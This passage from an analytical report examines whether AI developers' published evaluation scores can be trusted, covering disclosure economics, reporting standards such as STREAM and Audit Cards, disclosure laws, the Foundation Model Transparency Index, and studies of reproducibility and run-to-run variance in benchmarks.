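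Unravelling among AI developers would require that outsiders can verify claims, that developers lose nothing by disclosing, and that readers are suspicious and know which facts a developer has.

Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which a buyer can check easily, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check. Methodological detail can make a vague claim checkable. An outsider can't verify that a model is "excellent at coding" but can verify its score on 500 named problems with one attempt each and a published scaffold. This works reasonably well for public benchmarks and released models, but not for private test sets or models that only the company can run. Grossman also assumes that checking costs next to nothing, but large test suites are expensive to run.

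Even when a detailed report takes little effort to write, publishing it can leak test questions, enable misuse of attack methods, and help competitors by revealing details of a company's tools. A company with a good result may therefore have an honest reason to withhold details, which a company with a bad result can use as an excuse.

Economists have run laboratory experiments on whether readers are suspicious enough. Attention also matters, because few people read a whole system card. Milgrom considers a salesman with many facts about his product and a buyer who can take in only some of them. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst he mentioned. By this logic, someone who sees five headline scores should assume that the company's other results, on a comparable scale, are no better than the weakest of the five.

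The premise about known facts is the least realistic for AI. Milgrom says that his full-disclosure result requires, in effect, that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Outsiders usually can't tell which tests a company ran, or how many times. In the safeguards example, if half of all companies never ran the test, the companies at 90% and 60% would still publish. But the silent group would then include both the tested companies at 30% and many untested ones, whose safeguards block 60% of attacks on average. Readers who reason perfectly would put a silent company at 52.5%, so a company at 30% would gain by saying nothing. If a regulator or a customer made the test compulsory, a company could no longer pass as untested by staying silent.

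### When overstating does not pay

Grossman and Milgrom both rule out lying, and Grossman has laws against fraud in mind. Without that assumption, a company that considers overstating a score has to weigh the gain against the risk. Overstating does not pay when

*p* × *L* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of detection, *L* the penalty and *G* the gain. The penalty can be a fine, lost customers or a damaged reputation. If an inflated score would bring in $10 million and exposure would cost $100 million, the chance of detection has to exceed 10%.

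This version is slightly too simple, because honest companies can be punished too. In the earlier example, a rerun disagrees with 90% of wrong results but also with 20% of right ones. If the public punishes every disagreement, overstating a result raises the chance of being punished after a rerun by only 70 percentage points. With a penalty ten times the gain from overstating, a company does better to report honestly once the chance that someone reruns the test exceeds 1 ÷ (0.7 × 10), or about 14%.

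Detail can therefore help even if nobody reads it. When a company publishes its prompts, scaffold and number of attempts, a rerun becomes easier and so more likely. The company also can no longer blame a failed rerun on different settings. Suppose the risk of a failed rerun leads half of the companies that would have written a detailed report for a wrong result to write a vague one instead. The 0.6 in the first example falls to 0.3, and a detailed report on its own now moves the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. But if outsiders never rerun anything, the same report is no stronger evidence than before.

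Timing weakens the threat of correction for AI companies, because a company gains from a high score when it releases a model, while a correction may come after customers have moved on to the next one. A checker also has to be willing to publish bad news, which may depend on who pays it. Deterrence also works only on people who know they are overstating, and a company may not have noticed contamination in its training data. If penalties fall only on deliberate overstatement, it may prefer not to look for any contamination.

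Grossman also discusses a penalty that sellers can set for themselves. A client cannot easily judge a lawyer's skill, but can understand the offer "Pay me $1,000 if I lose and $10,000 if I win." A weak lawyer loses more often, so he would earn less from this offer. An AI company could similarly promise to pay $1 million if an independent rerun disagreed with its score. At the rates above, each rerun would cost an honest company $200,000 on average and a company that overstated its score $900,000. Both sides would have to agree beforehand on what counts as disagreement, and the promise would not show whether the test was good.

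Outside checks can also lead a company to reveal more or less. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, compare the costs that a sender of information may face. When concealing or falsifying is costly, more information from one source tends, under some conditions, to encourage more from the others. When disclosure is costly, the effect can reverse, because a company that expects an outside test to correct readers' beliefs has less reason to disclose. In that case, better outside information can leave readers worse off overall.

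### Relying on people who know more

These calculations all require judging how probable a report or a rerun would be if the result were wrong, and most readers cannot do that. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that they can still believe a result rationally, because a layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons without being able to understand the expert's reasons. Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 working years in total collecting the data, and many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. Scientists rarely repeat each other's experiments unless the result is important and something about it seems suspicious. Someone who asks a second expert about the first must then rely on the second expert too.

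Hardwig makes an exception for experts who have a stake in the answer, to whom a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer. Bias matters less among fellow experts, who can test the argument themselves and will detect the bias. A company that tests its own product has an obvious stake, so even a detailed report gives a layperson little reason to defer to the company. The detail is useful mainly to other experts, and a layperson needs to know whether any experts without a stake have examined it.

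Machery (2025) argues in *Science Without Trust* that science doesn't have to rest on trust. A baseball manager doesn't trust even the best hitter to hit the ball, since Ty Cobb's record career average was only .366. The manager relies on the hitter anyway, assuming that he can hit and will try. Machery thinks scientists can likewise act on each other's reports without assuming that they are well founded. A lost hiker who gets uncertain directions will follow them but ask again at the next chance. Hardwig could answer that people still need evidence of who is competent and sincere, and that outsiders get most of it from other people. Machery's argument also covers only relations among scientists, not the public. But it is sensible to treat a company's own score as the hiker treats the directions, using it as a working estimate until someone else has tested the model.

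O'Neill objects that openness removes secrecy, when the real threat to trust is deception. People who know that everything they write will become public may write bland references or bend the truth. She also observes that trust seems to have fallen as transparency increased, but this is weak evidence, since many other things changed in those years and she herself doubts that opinion polls measure whom people really trust. One reply is that secrecy protects deceivers, and that nobody can check an evaluation whose settings are secret. O'Neill can accept most of this, because she wants people to have information "whose accuracy they can check and assess for themselves", and she wants institutions to account for their work to independent judges with enough time and experience to assess it. By that standard, an evaluator should publish the settings needed to rerun its evaluation, and long statements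 about its commitment to rigour would add nothing.

True statements can also mislead. Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, argues that disclosing how an algorithm works can be manipulative when people choose what to show for its effect and don't care whether it gives the audience good reasons. A company could likewise choose accurate details about an evaluation because they reassure readers, without caring whether they are good reasons to believe the result.

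The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, thinks that O'Neill understates the harm. In O'Neill's account, experts keep doing the same work and invent reasons for public use. Nguyen argues that they may also change the work, keeping only what they can justify to non-experts. For example, the rating organisation Charity Navigator long judged charities mainly by how little they spent on overhead. Charities competed for donations by cutting staff and administration so far that they became less effective. An evaluator under similar pressure might drop a test that depends on skilled reading of a model's answers and keep one with a simple pass mark.

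Defenders of openness can reply with Jeremy Bentham's argument, which Nguyen quotes, that in making laws "suspicion cannot possibly be carried to too high a pitch", because power corrupts. AI companies have power and a financial interest in their scores. Nguyen concedes that surveillance is most justified when the people under scrutiny are likely to be biased and the overseers are careful and well-meaning. He also says that disclosure to other experts does less damage than disclosure to the public, though it still does some. Most methodological disclosure is to experts, since only specialists can use a configuration file. The headline score is more like Charity Navigator's rating, and specialists need the details behind it to show where it misleads.

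The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen, writing about scientists who use AI systems that nobody fully understands, holds that researchers must be able to give others everything they need to judge whether a conclusion is valid. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that human experts could not meet this demand either if it covered everything that led them to a conclusion. A radiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease can point to the plaques on a scan and describe her training and record of accuracy, but she cannot fully explain how her mind reached the diagnosis.

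A defender of openness can accept this and ask only for what another expert needs to test the conclusion. The radiologist's record meets that demand only if someone has compared her earlier diagnoses with what later turned out to be true. Peters also suggests that how much we trust a result should depend on how much uncertainty remains. An evaluator who has to withhold some test questions can therefore still earn a good deal of trust if an outsider with no stake in the result has examined those questions.

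## What reporting standards ask for and what published reports contain

If a detail is more valuable when it is harder to supply for a wrong result, a good reporting standard should ask for the details careless evaluators find hardest to provide. The first standards had a simpler aim. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that developers publish a model card with each trained model, a short document stating the model's purpose and how well it performed for different groups of people. Today's system cards descend from model cards. Similar proposals covered AI services (FactSheets) and datasets (Datasheets).

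These formats fit current models poorly. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers on evaluation reporting and points out that the original model card does not require developers to link each claimed ability to a benchmark, a prompt and a metric. The model card also has no set place for safety tests. A FactSheet may describe a service that combines several models, and a Datasheet describes only the data. Dhar and colleagues designed a form to fill these gaps and completed it for three models. The completed form for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base has no metric for 6 of the 11 ability benchmarks and no entries for safety tests or outside risk assessments.

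Medical researchers have more detailed reporting guidelines. *Frontier Lag* (2026) lists several for studies of medical AI, including the 19-item TRIPOD-LLM. But a medical study usually has to satisfy a journal's editors and reviewers, while a company can publish a system card on its own website without outside approval.

### STREAM and three reports marked against it

The most detailed standard for AI companies covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six categories:

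| Category | Criteria | Examples of what the report should give |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat in question; results that would rule a dangerous ability in or out; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number of questions; who or what graded the answers; how far graders agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Exact model version; safeguards active during the test; how testers tried to draw out the model's best performance |
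| Model performance | 3 | Average or best score; number of runs; uncertainty; results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Human scores and how the testers recruited those people, or a reason for having no human comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | Evidence that would have changed the conclusion; notable disagreements; time allowed for interpreting results before release |

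No single test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some apply only when people grade the answers and others only when a model does. If publishing a detail would help an attacker, the company can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the report. McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, not of the test or the conclusions.

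The criterion about evidence that would have changed the conclusion is especially useful to a sceptical reader, because a company that says beforehand which scores would count as dangerous will find it harder to explain away a bad result. STREAM therefore also asks whether the company registered those conditions in advance.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with the standard. The researchers chose the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because they were among the most detailed available. For most tests, two researchers marked the report separately, and then all three researchers settled disagreements. They also invited the companies to object before finalizing the marks.

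Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, and 8 were met fully. The reports met far fewer criteria for any single test. OpenAI's report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's at most 5 of 19. Companies could therefore improve their reports considerably just by disclosing the kinds of information their competitors already publish.

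None of the reports met the other seven criteria. They gave no sample questions, no full account of elicitation and no concrete conditions that would have reversed their conclusions. The missing detail about elicitation matters most for safety claims, because a reader cannot tell whether a low score came from a weak model or an inadequate attempt to draw out its abilities.

An omission can also make a published score hard to interpret. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, they found that the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of these comparisons is rough because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

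The comparison's three authors also helped write STREAM, and they accept that reasonable people could mark some items differently. The three reports came out before STREAM, so the marks cannot show whether companies have since followed it. The authors' impression is that reports have become more detailed over time.

### Who did the testing, and who paid them

STREAM asks for little information about the people who ran the test. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form that asks for the assessors' expertise and background, what they assessed and how, and what access, time and computing power they had. It also asks how the company chose the assessors, who paid them, and whether anyone independent reviewed the work. Access matters, for example, because an assessor who could test a model only with its safeguards on cannot say much about what it would do without them.

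Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on leading AI systems from 2023 to early 2025 to see how much of this information evaluators already publish. They gave each item 0 points if the information was missing, 1 if it was minimal and 2 if it was thorough. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how assessors were chosen and paid. Only three reports had any information on choosing and paying assessors, and it was mostly about contracts with the people who provided human comparison scores.

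Outside assessors did no better. The sampled reports from METR, the evaluation company Apollo Research and government AI safety institutes all scored zero on selection and pay. These organisations may well have been independent, but readers could not judge that from their reports. One interviewee told Staufer and colleagues that evaluators omit such information partly because they lack time and partly because they think technical details are enough.

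Staufer and colleagues examined 21 laws, voluntary standards and company policies. Only eight called for disclosure about the selection and pay of assessors or related matters of integrity, and only two called for disclosure of access and resources.

ISED's guidance is broader than either form and applies to any evaluator. It recommends reporting, at a minimum, the test's purpose, the method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty and limits, and any conflicts of interest. It gives good reasons for putting purpose first. A model could do well on a test in which an ordinary user asks a question once, but badly on one in which an attacker rewords the same question hundreds of times.

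ISED also asks evaluators who use one model to grade another to give the grader's version and prompt, and to say how much people checked its grading. It expects more disclosure for systems that pose greater risks, and it distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. A developer may need the full details of an attack to fix a weakness that the public should hear about only in outline. The guidance is voluntary. ISED doubts that a rigid form would be better, because it might encourage evaluators to game it.

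### What the law makes companies publish

The European Union and California both require AI developers to publish some information. The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and following a code of practice is one way to meet them. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the duties took effect in August 2025, with penalties from August 2026. By the end of 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer had signed the whole code, xAI had signed part of it, and Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed.

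The code's safety chapter covers the most capable models. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, including its evaluation results. They publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The code only encourages companies to consider publishing other technical documentation. Wan and colleagues, one of whom helped write the code, say that the Act requires little public disclosure from these developers, although they must publish a summary of their training data.

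California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, gives the public somewhat more information. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. When such a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

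Nothing on that list requires a company to disclose its prompts, the number of runs or a confidence interval, so a report could satisfy SB 53 and fail most of STREAM. But the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which no voluntary standard can do. The fine is at most $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies of that size, so damage to a company's reputation is probably the stronger deterrent.

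### A hundred thousand results in one database

Studies of a few documents can examine them closely, but those documents may be unusual. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a separate project from the similarly named EvalCards, instead covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Its software combines published results from leaderboards, developers and a shared repository called Every Eval Ever.

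For each combination of model, benchmark and metric, the software checks for the settings needed to rerun the test. Every test needs the sampling temperature and the maximum output length. Agent tests also need the harness, the evaluation plan and the evaluation limits. Of 50,461 combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one of the required settings. The maximum output length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. For these pairs, the developers' entries included an average of 0.0% of the basic fields, and the outsiders' entries included 16.6%.

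A blank field means that the database has no value, but the evaluator may still have published one. Much of the data came from automatic conversion and from copying leaderboards, and Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that a field can be blank because nobody captured the information. For example, a temperature setting that a developer mentions on page 90 of a system card may never have reached the database. This may partly explain the figure of zero for developers, since Reed and colleagues found that many model reports give some basic information about elicitation. The study by Reuel and colleagues is strong evidence that people cannot look up test settings in any standard place, but weaker evidence that developers keep them secret.

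The database's documentation figure has a similar weakness. The median benchmark had entries for three of the 28 fields in a form (10.7%). But the software fills in many of these fields from machine-written descriptions, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. For the other two-thirds, those fields would have been blank even if the benchmarks' makers had documented them well.

Reuel and colleagues also looked at how often anyone could compare results from two sources. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, and that party was often not the developer. Results from the developer alone were most common for agent benchmarks (15.1%), where the scaffold and hardware can change scores a great deal, and least common for safety benchmarks (0.8%).

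When several organisations had reported a score on the same metric, the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups, or 51.9%. Across all the pairs that more than one party had reported, the rate was 7.2%, so the higher figure is not a general rate of disagreement. The 5% threshold ignores random variation, so two correct runs of a short test could differ by more than that by chance. The organisations may also have had good reasons to use different settings. Readers cannot treat scores that differ this much as interchangeable, but the gap does not show which score, if either, is wrong.

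Smaller studies of model cards suggest that the gaps are not evenly spread. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. More than 90% covered evaluation metrics, but few covered safety evaluation, bias or limitations in depth. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that safety sections often include the warning that a model "may generate harmful content" but no description of how anyone tested it. The number of downloads did not predict how complete a model's documentation was, but what the card covered was closely linked to who developed the model.

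### Did companies become less open in 2025?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Its average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.7 in 2025, the first edition to change the questions. Many people took the fall as a sign of growing secrecy. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* gives that reading in its title, though it also notes the change in questions.

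Only 9 of the 100 questions stayed the same, 55 were new, and the rest were modified, merged or split versions of old ones. Some questions became stricter. For example, a company previously earned a point for any clear description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

The group of companies changed too. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged about 21 points, while the nine companies that had also taken part in 2024 averaged about 49. Wan and colleagues give the change in score for eight of those nine, an average fall of about 6 points, and describe the ninth company's fall as slight. Roughly two-thirds of the 17-point drop therefore comes from scoring different companies.

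Even the remaining 6 points are hard to interpret, because they combine steep falls at Mistral (37 points), Meta (29) and OpenAI (14) with large gains at IBM (31) and Writer (16). Mistral wrote its own submission in 2024 but not in 2025, when the Index team had to search for the information itself. Companies whose submissions the team wrote scored about half as much as the others, partly because the team could not find unpublished facts. Companies' own submissions had also raised the 2024 average by revealing new information, on a mean of 16.6 questions per company according to Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the Index. All 14 companies wrote a submission in 2024, but only 7 of 13 did in 2025.

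Some companies did become less open. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but gave no answer in 2025, and Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report. But only nine questions stayed the same, which is too few to measure precisely how much of the fall in scores came from stricter marking.

Only about nine of the Index's 100 questions concern evaluation, and most of the others cover topics such as training data, energy and customers, so the answers on evaluation are more useful here than the total score. Twelve of the 13 companies published results of ability tests, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts needed to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers could not rule out contamination for any of them. Four companies published results of risk tests when they released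 their models, and only IBM made those tests reproducible. These counts do not depend on any comparison with earlier years. Two people scored every answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time.

### Twelve papers that introduced benchmarks

Academic researchers also leave out settings. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began the audit in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* after finding two scores on SWE-bench Verified, for nominally the same model, that were about ten points apart. The two sources had used different scaffolds, and after an afternoon of reading the researchers could not tell which score to cite. They checked whether papers that introduced well-known benchmarks disclosed five things: the exact version of the benchmark, the harness, the model settings, the cost, and a breakdown of failures. They scored each item 0, 0.5 or 1.

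The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older benchmarks with fixed questions averaged 0.66, with the harness left out of their scores because it did not apply. The original SWE-bench paper scored 0.20. None of the agent papers reported the money spent, the time taken or the amount of text processed in running the tests. None identified its software environment by a digest, a fingerprint computed from the contents of the files. Several gave a name instead, but the maintainers can change what a name refers to.

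The difference between 0.38 and 0.66 is less certain than these omissions. One person did all the scoring in one pass, and some of the marks seem inconsistent. The paper on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, got full marks for cost because it reported the computing used in training. The SWE-bench paper also reported this and got zero. Giving MBPP zero as well would have lowered the average for the older benchmarks from 0.66 to 0.59. AgentBench, a collection of agent tests, got full marks for its model settings, while the SWE-bench paper got half marks for much the same information. Moghadasi and Ghaderi, who released their scoring notes, call their work a pilot and say that a second auditor could reasonably change several scores.

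### A full form and a sound test

Anyone can confirm that a report lacks a confidence interval or sample question, so counting which items are present is a good way to find omissions. It does little to detect false statements, because a false number still counts as present. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found no misstatements in the twelve papers they reviewed, but they read only the papers and the accompanying code pages and ran none of the tests. They could have noticed a false statement only if it contradicted something else they had read.

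A true and complete entry can still mislead readers. OpenAI's report on o3 included a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories and correctly stated that each question had a single right option. o3 and the earlier model o1 both scored 59% on that version, which suggested that the new model was no better. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, in which they had to find every correct option, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier version could probably no longer distinguish the two models. OpenAI had disclosed the format, but readers also needed to know that a harder one existed and that it would change the result.

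Companies can also learn to write answers in the format the Index expects. IBM scored 95 points, the highest in the Index's history, and Wan and colleagues note that almost all of its answers copied the format of the examples they had sent out. An honest company following instructions would do this, but a company with poor tests could too. Similarly, an audit report earns full marks for disclosure about review if it states openly that nobody reviewed the work and explains why. This is a reasonable measure of candour, but a reader who sees only the total score might think a review had taken place.

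Staufer and colleagues accept that outsiders will often struggle to verify the claims in a completed audit card, and note that other fields rely on formal scrutiny and occasional lawsuits. Outsiders can easily check some entries, such as published code or a digest, but they cannot test a statement that experts reviewed the questions carefully. Most scoring schemes give both kinds of entry the same weight, so a company can raise its score substantially without making its results easier to check.

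## What happens when evaluations are run again

A report can have every field of a form filled in and still leave out something another team would need. The most direct way to find out is to try to reproduce the result. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) tried this with the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of the years 2012, 2014 and 2016, well before today's language models. Eight of the 30 papers needed data or hardware that the team could not realistically get, so it attempted the other 22. The team spent at most 40 hours on each paper and did not contact the authors, because it thought the published documentation should be enough.

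### Code, data and a 40-hour limit

Seven of the 22 papers came with both code and data, and the team reproduced six of them at least in part. The other 15 came with only data, so the team wrote the code itself from each paper's description. It reproduced five of those.

Twelve of the 22 papers described their implementation ambiguously. A programmer working from such a description has to guess at choices that the original code contains, including those the authors never thought to mention. Shared code can therefore pass on some of the unwritten knowledge that the laboratories Collins studied gained by visiting a working laser. For two papers, the code was available only as compiled programs, which outsiders can run but not read, and the team reproduced neither paper.

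Papers with better data documentation were also more likely to be reproduced. In five papers the named dataset did not match the version online, and four did not describe how the data was split between training and testing. The team reproduced none of these papers. Poor code documentation did not seem to matter. The team reproduced all four papers that left out their random seeds and all three that did not make clear which version of the code they had used. Gundersen and colleagues conclude that sharing some code is enough, even if it is incomplete or badly documented. But the team reproduced six of the seven papers that shared code, and most of these code problems can arise only in such papers, so almost any flaw in shared code would have looked harmless.

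Some of the results counted as reproduced were also limited, since a paper counted as partly reproduced even if only one of its experiments agreed with the original. For one of the six successes with shared code, the team had finished only one of ten experiments. It finished every experiment for only three papers, none of which had shared code. Among the ten unsuccessful papers without shared code, the team got no result for five. It ran out of time on three of those, so more hours might have raised the reproduction rate for papers without code.

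The samples of 7 and 15 papers are small, so the success rates are uncertain. The 95% intervals run from 49% to 97% for papers with code and data, and from 15% to 58% for papers with data only. If sharing code made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time. If one of the six successes had failed, that figure would be 17%. Researchers also chose whether to share their code, and careful researchers may be more likely both to publish it and to get results that hold up.

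Other attempts have produced very different rates. Gundersen and colleagues cite a study in which Raff rewrote the algorithms from 255 papers without using the authors' code and reproduced 63.5%, then 84% after contacting authors. They also cite a team that had code and data for eight papers on language processing and reproduced only 25%. The rate seems to depend heavily on who does the work, how long they have and what they count as success.

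*RECLAIM* (2026) tested AI agents on the same kind of task. The strongest agent reproduced 41% of papers that had released code, data and the trained model, 27% of papers that had not released the trained model, and 12% of papers without code. These rates depend on the agent's skill as well as on the papers, and each group contains different papers. Still, papers with code were reproduced more often, as in the human study, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the earlier result.

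### From 22 papers to 56,800

Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used the two rates from the 2024 study to estimate how reproducible the whole field has become. Gundersen is an author of both studies. A language model read 56,800 papers published at five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024 and recorded whether each one had open code, open data and five other kinds of documentation. Among the empirical papers, the share with both code and data rose from 11% to 64%. Another 27% of the 2024 papers had open data but no code, so the estimate for that year is

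0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 ≈ 0.64

The same calculation for 2014 gives 28%. Reproducibility therefore appears to have more than doubled in ten years, but Coakley and colleagues inferred the rise from documentation, "not direct testing", without rerunning experiments from any of the 56,800 papers.

The inference assumes that the rates of 86% and 33% held at every conference in every year. A paper counted as having open code if it mentioned a link, even if the link was broken or the code was incomplete. Only 13% of papers did this in 2014, and their authors may have been unusually keen to help others repeat their work. By 2024 the share was 69%, and code that authors release because everyone else does may be harder to use. The 86% and 33% rates also come from small samples. Using the lower ends of both intervals gives a 2024 estimate of about 35%, and using the upper ends gives about 78%.

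The study is much better evidence about what authors report than about whether their results can be reproduced. It also offers a rough test of reporting requirements, because four of the conferences introduced reproducibility checklists during the period and the fifth introduced an optional statement. For each conference, the researchers compared how fast seven kinds of documentation were spreading before and after the change. Only 15 of the 35 trends sped up, which is no better than chance, and most of the improvement had begun before the changes. A checklist could still have helped in ways this comparison would miss, since a practice most authors already follow has little room to spread.

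### One model, two scores

Rerunning a language-model benchmark should be easier than rebuilding a research project, because the questions, the harness and often the model are available to download. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran 14 benchmarks from Stanford's HELM suite on three small open models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, and compared the new scores with the published ones question by question.

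The questions in the published run and the rerun could be matched for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark. The other three all came from a benchmark that asks whether two product listings describe the same item. Both runs had 1,000 questions with the same numbering, but they had no questions in common. HELM builds this benchmark by merging two product lists and drawing a sample with a fixed random seed. A newer version of pandas, a common data-handling library, puts the merged rows in a different order, so the same seed picks different rows. Going back to the older version reproduced the published questions. Anyone who had matched answers by question number would have compared answers to different questions without noticing.

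The largest of the other mismatches came from a problem in the published run. On a reasoning benchmark, Pythia's recorded answers were empty and scored zero. The model had produced text, but each answer began with a line break, which HELM's settings treated as the signal to stop, so the software trimmed the rest. The rerun used different software to run the model, and its recorded answers were not empty and some scored above zero. On a benchmark of factual recall, about 92% of the individual scores agreed, which is roughly what random sampling would produce at the temperature HELM used. Some smaller differences, mostly in Pythia's answers, remain unexplained because the records include too little detail about how the published run served the model.

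Conditions for this rerun were unusually good because Stanford had kept the individual questions and answers as well as the totals. From the totals alone, the team could have seen that two scores differed but not why. Researchers do not always keep such records. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, found that 83% of the systems came with code but only 38% with random seeds and records of the runs.

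Two runs can differ even more when both work as intended. In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA 65B scored far lower there than in its own paper. The test was MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three programs for running it. They worded the prompts slightly differently and had different rules for what counted as the model's answer:

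| Program | What counts as the answer | LLaMA 65B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MMLU code | The most probable of the letters A to D | 63.6% | 55.8% |
| HELM | The letter, but only if the model would actually write it next | 63.7% | 57.1% |
| EleutherAI harness, as of January 2023 | The most probable of the four full answers, letter and text together | 48.8% | 52.7% |

Hugging Face's leaderboard ran the MMLU benchmark with the EleutherAI harness, which put Falcon 40B ahead of LLaMA 65B. Two other programs for running MMLU put LLaMA ahead by roughly 7 points. GPT-NeoX-20B, an older model, scored about 7 points higher on the EleutherAI harness than on the other two, so no fixed correction could convert one program's scores into another's. All three programs were public, so Hugging Face could trace the difference, and volunteers later changed the harness to match the original code.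 A year later, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reported that developers were still using non-standard prompts for their MMLU scores. Stanford CRFM therefore tested models with the same simple prompts and published every prompt and answer.

A comparison can go wrong in this way whenever someone copies a rival model's score from another report. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Only eight reran the rival models under a single set-up, and 22 copied some or all of the comparison scores.

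Evaluators can check part of this problem without running the model again. *What FLARE's Published Numbers Actually Measure* (2026) uses outputs that a harness has already saved to measure how much the score depends on the rule for extracting the model's answer. If the score doesn't depend on that rule, a reader can rule out answer extraction as the cause of a disagreement, at least for that configuration.

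### Twenty-three runs of the same test

Scores also change when nobody alters the software. LiveMCPBench tests how well agents use a large collection of software tools. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran the same agent 23 times on the same 95 tasks. The average score was 69.4%, but single runs ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

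Suppose two companies each run their own agent once, and both agents vary by this much. The difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of

√2 × 5.4 ≈ 7.6 points

If the agents were equally good, the difference between a single run of each would stay within 1.96 × 7.6, or about 15 points, 95% of the time, so a smaller gap can be chance. This margin falls to about 7 points with five runs of each agent and to 3 points with 25.

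Part of the variation comes from the agent and part from the grader. LiveMCPBench's default scoring software uses a language model to write new criteria for each task and then judge the agent's work against them, so identical work could be judged by different criteria in different runs. Because the 23 runs combine both sources, they do not show how much a fixed set of criteria would reduce the variation. If each task had its own fixed chance of success, independent of the others, the standard deviation across runs could not exceed about 4.7 points. The measured value is slightly higher, which may mean that something affected many tasks at once in some runs, but 23 runs are too few to be sure.

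LiveMCPBench is an extreme case. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran SWE-bench Verified ten times for each of 12 set-ups, for a total of 60,000 attempts at its problems. Within each set-up, the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to 0, which in theory makes a model's output fully predictable, did not remove the variation. Tiny numerical differences in the computation could still change an early step, and the agent then followed a different path.

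Scores on large question-and-answer tests are steadier. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-language models, gives results from three runs of each benchmark, and almost 90% of the scores varied by less than a point between runs. The tests that varied most tended to be small, such as one with 100 questions. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which asks agents to make programs run faster, and *AgentLens* (2026), which tests coding agents, fall between these extremes. The last column of the table below shows the result of the calculation for two single runs of each test.

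| Test | Runs per set-up | Standard deviation, in points | Gap that chance could produce, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMCPBench | 23 | 5.4 | 15 |
| Accelerate Bench | 3 | 0.6 to 3.9 | 2 to 11 |
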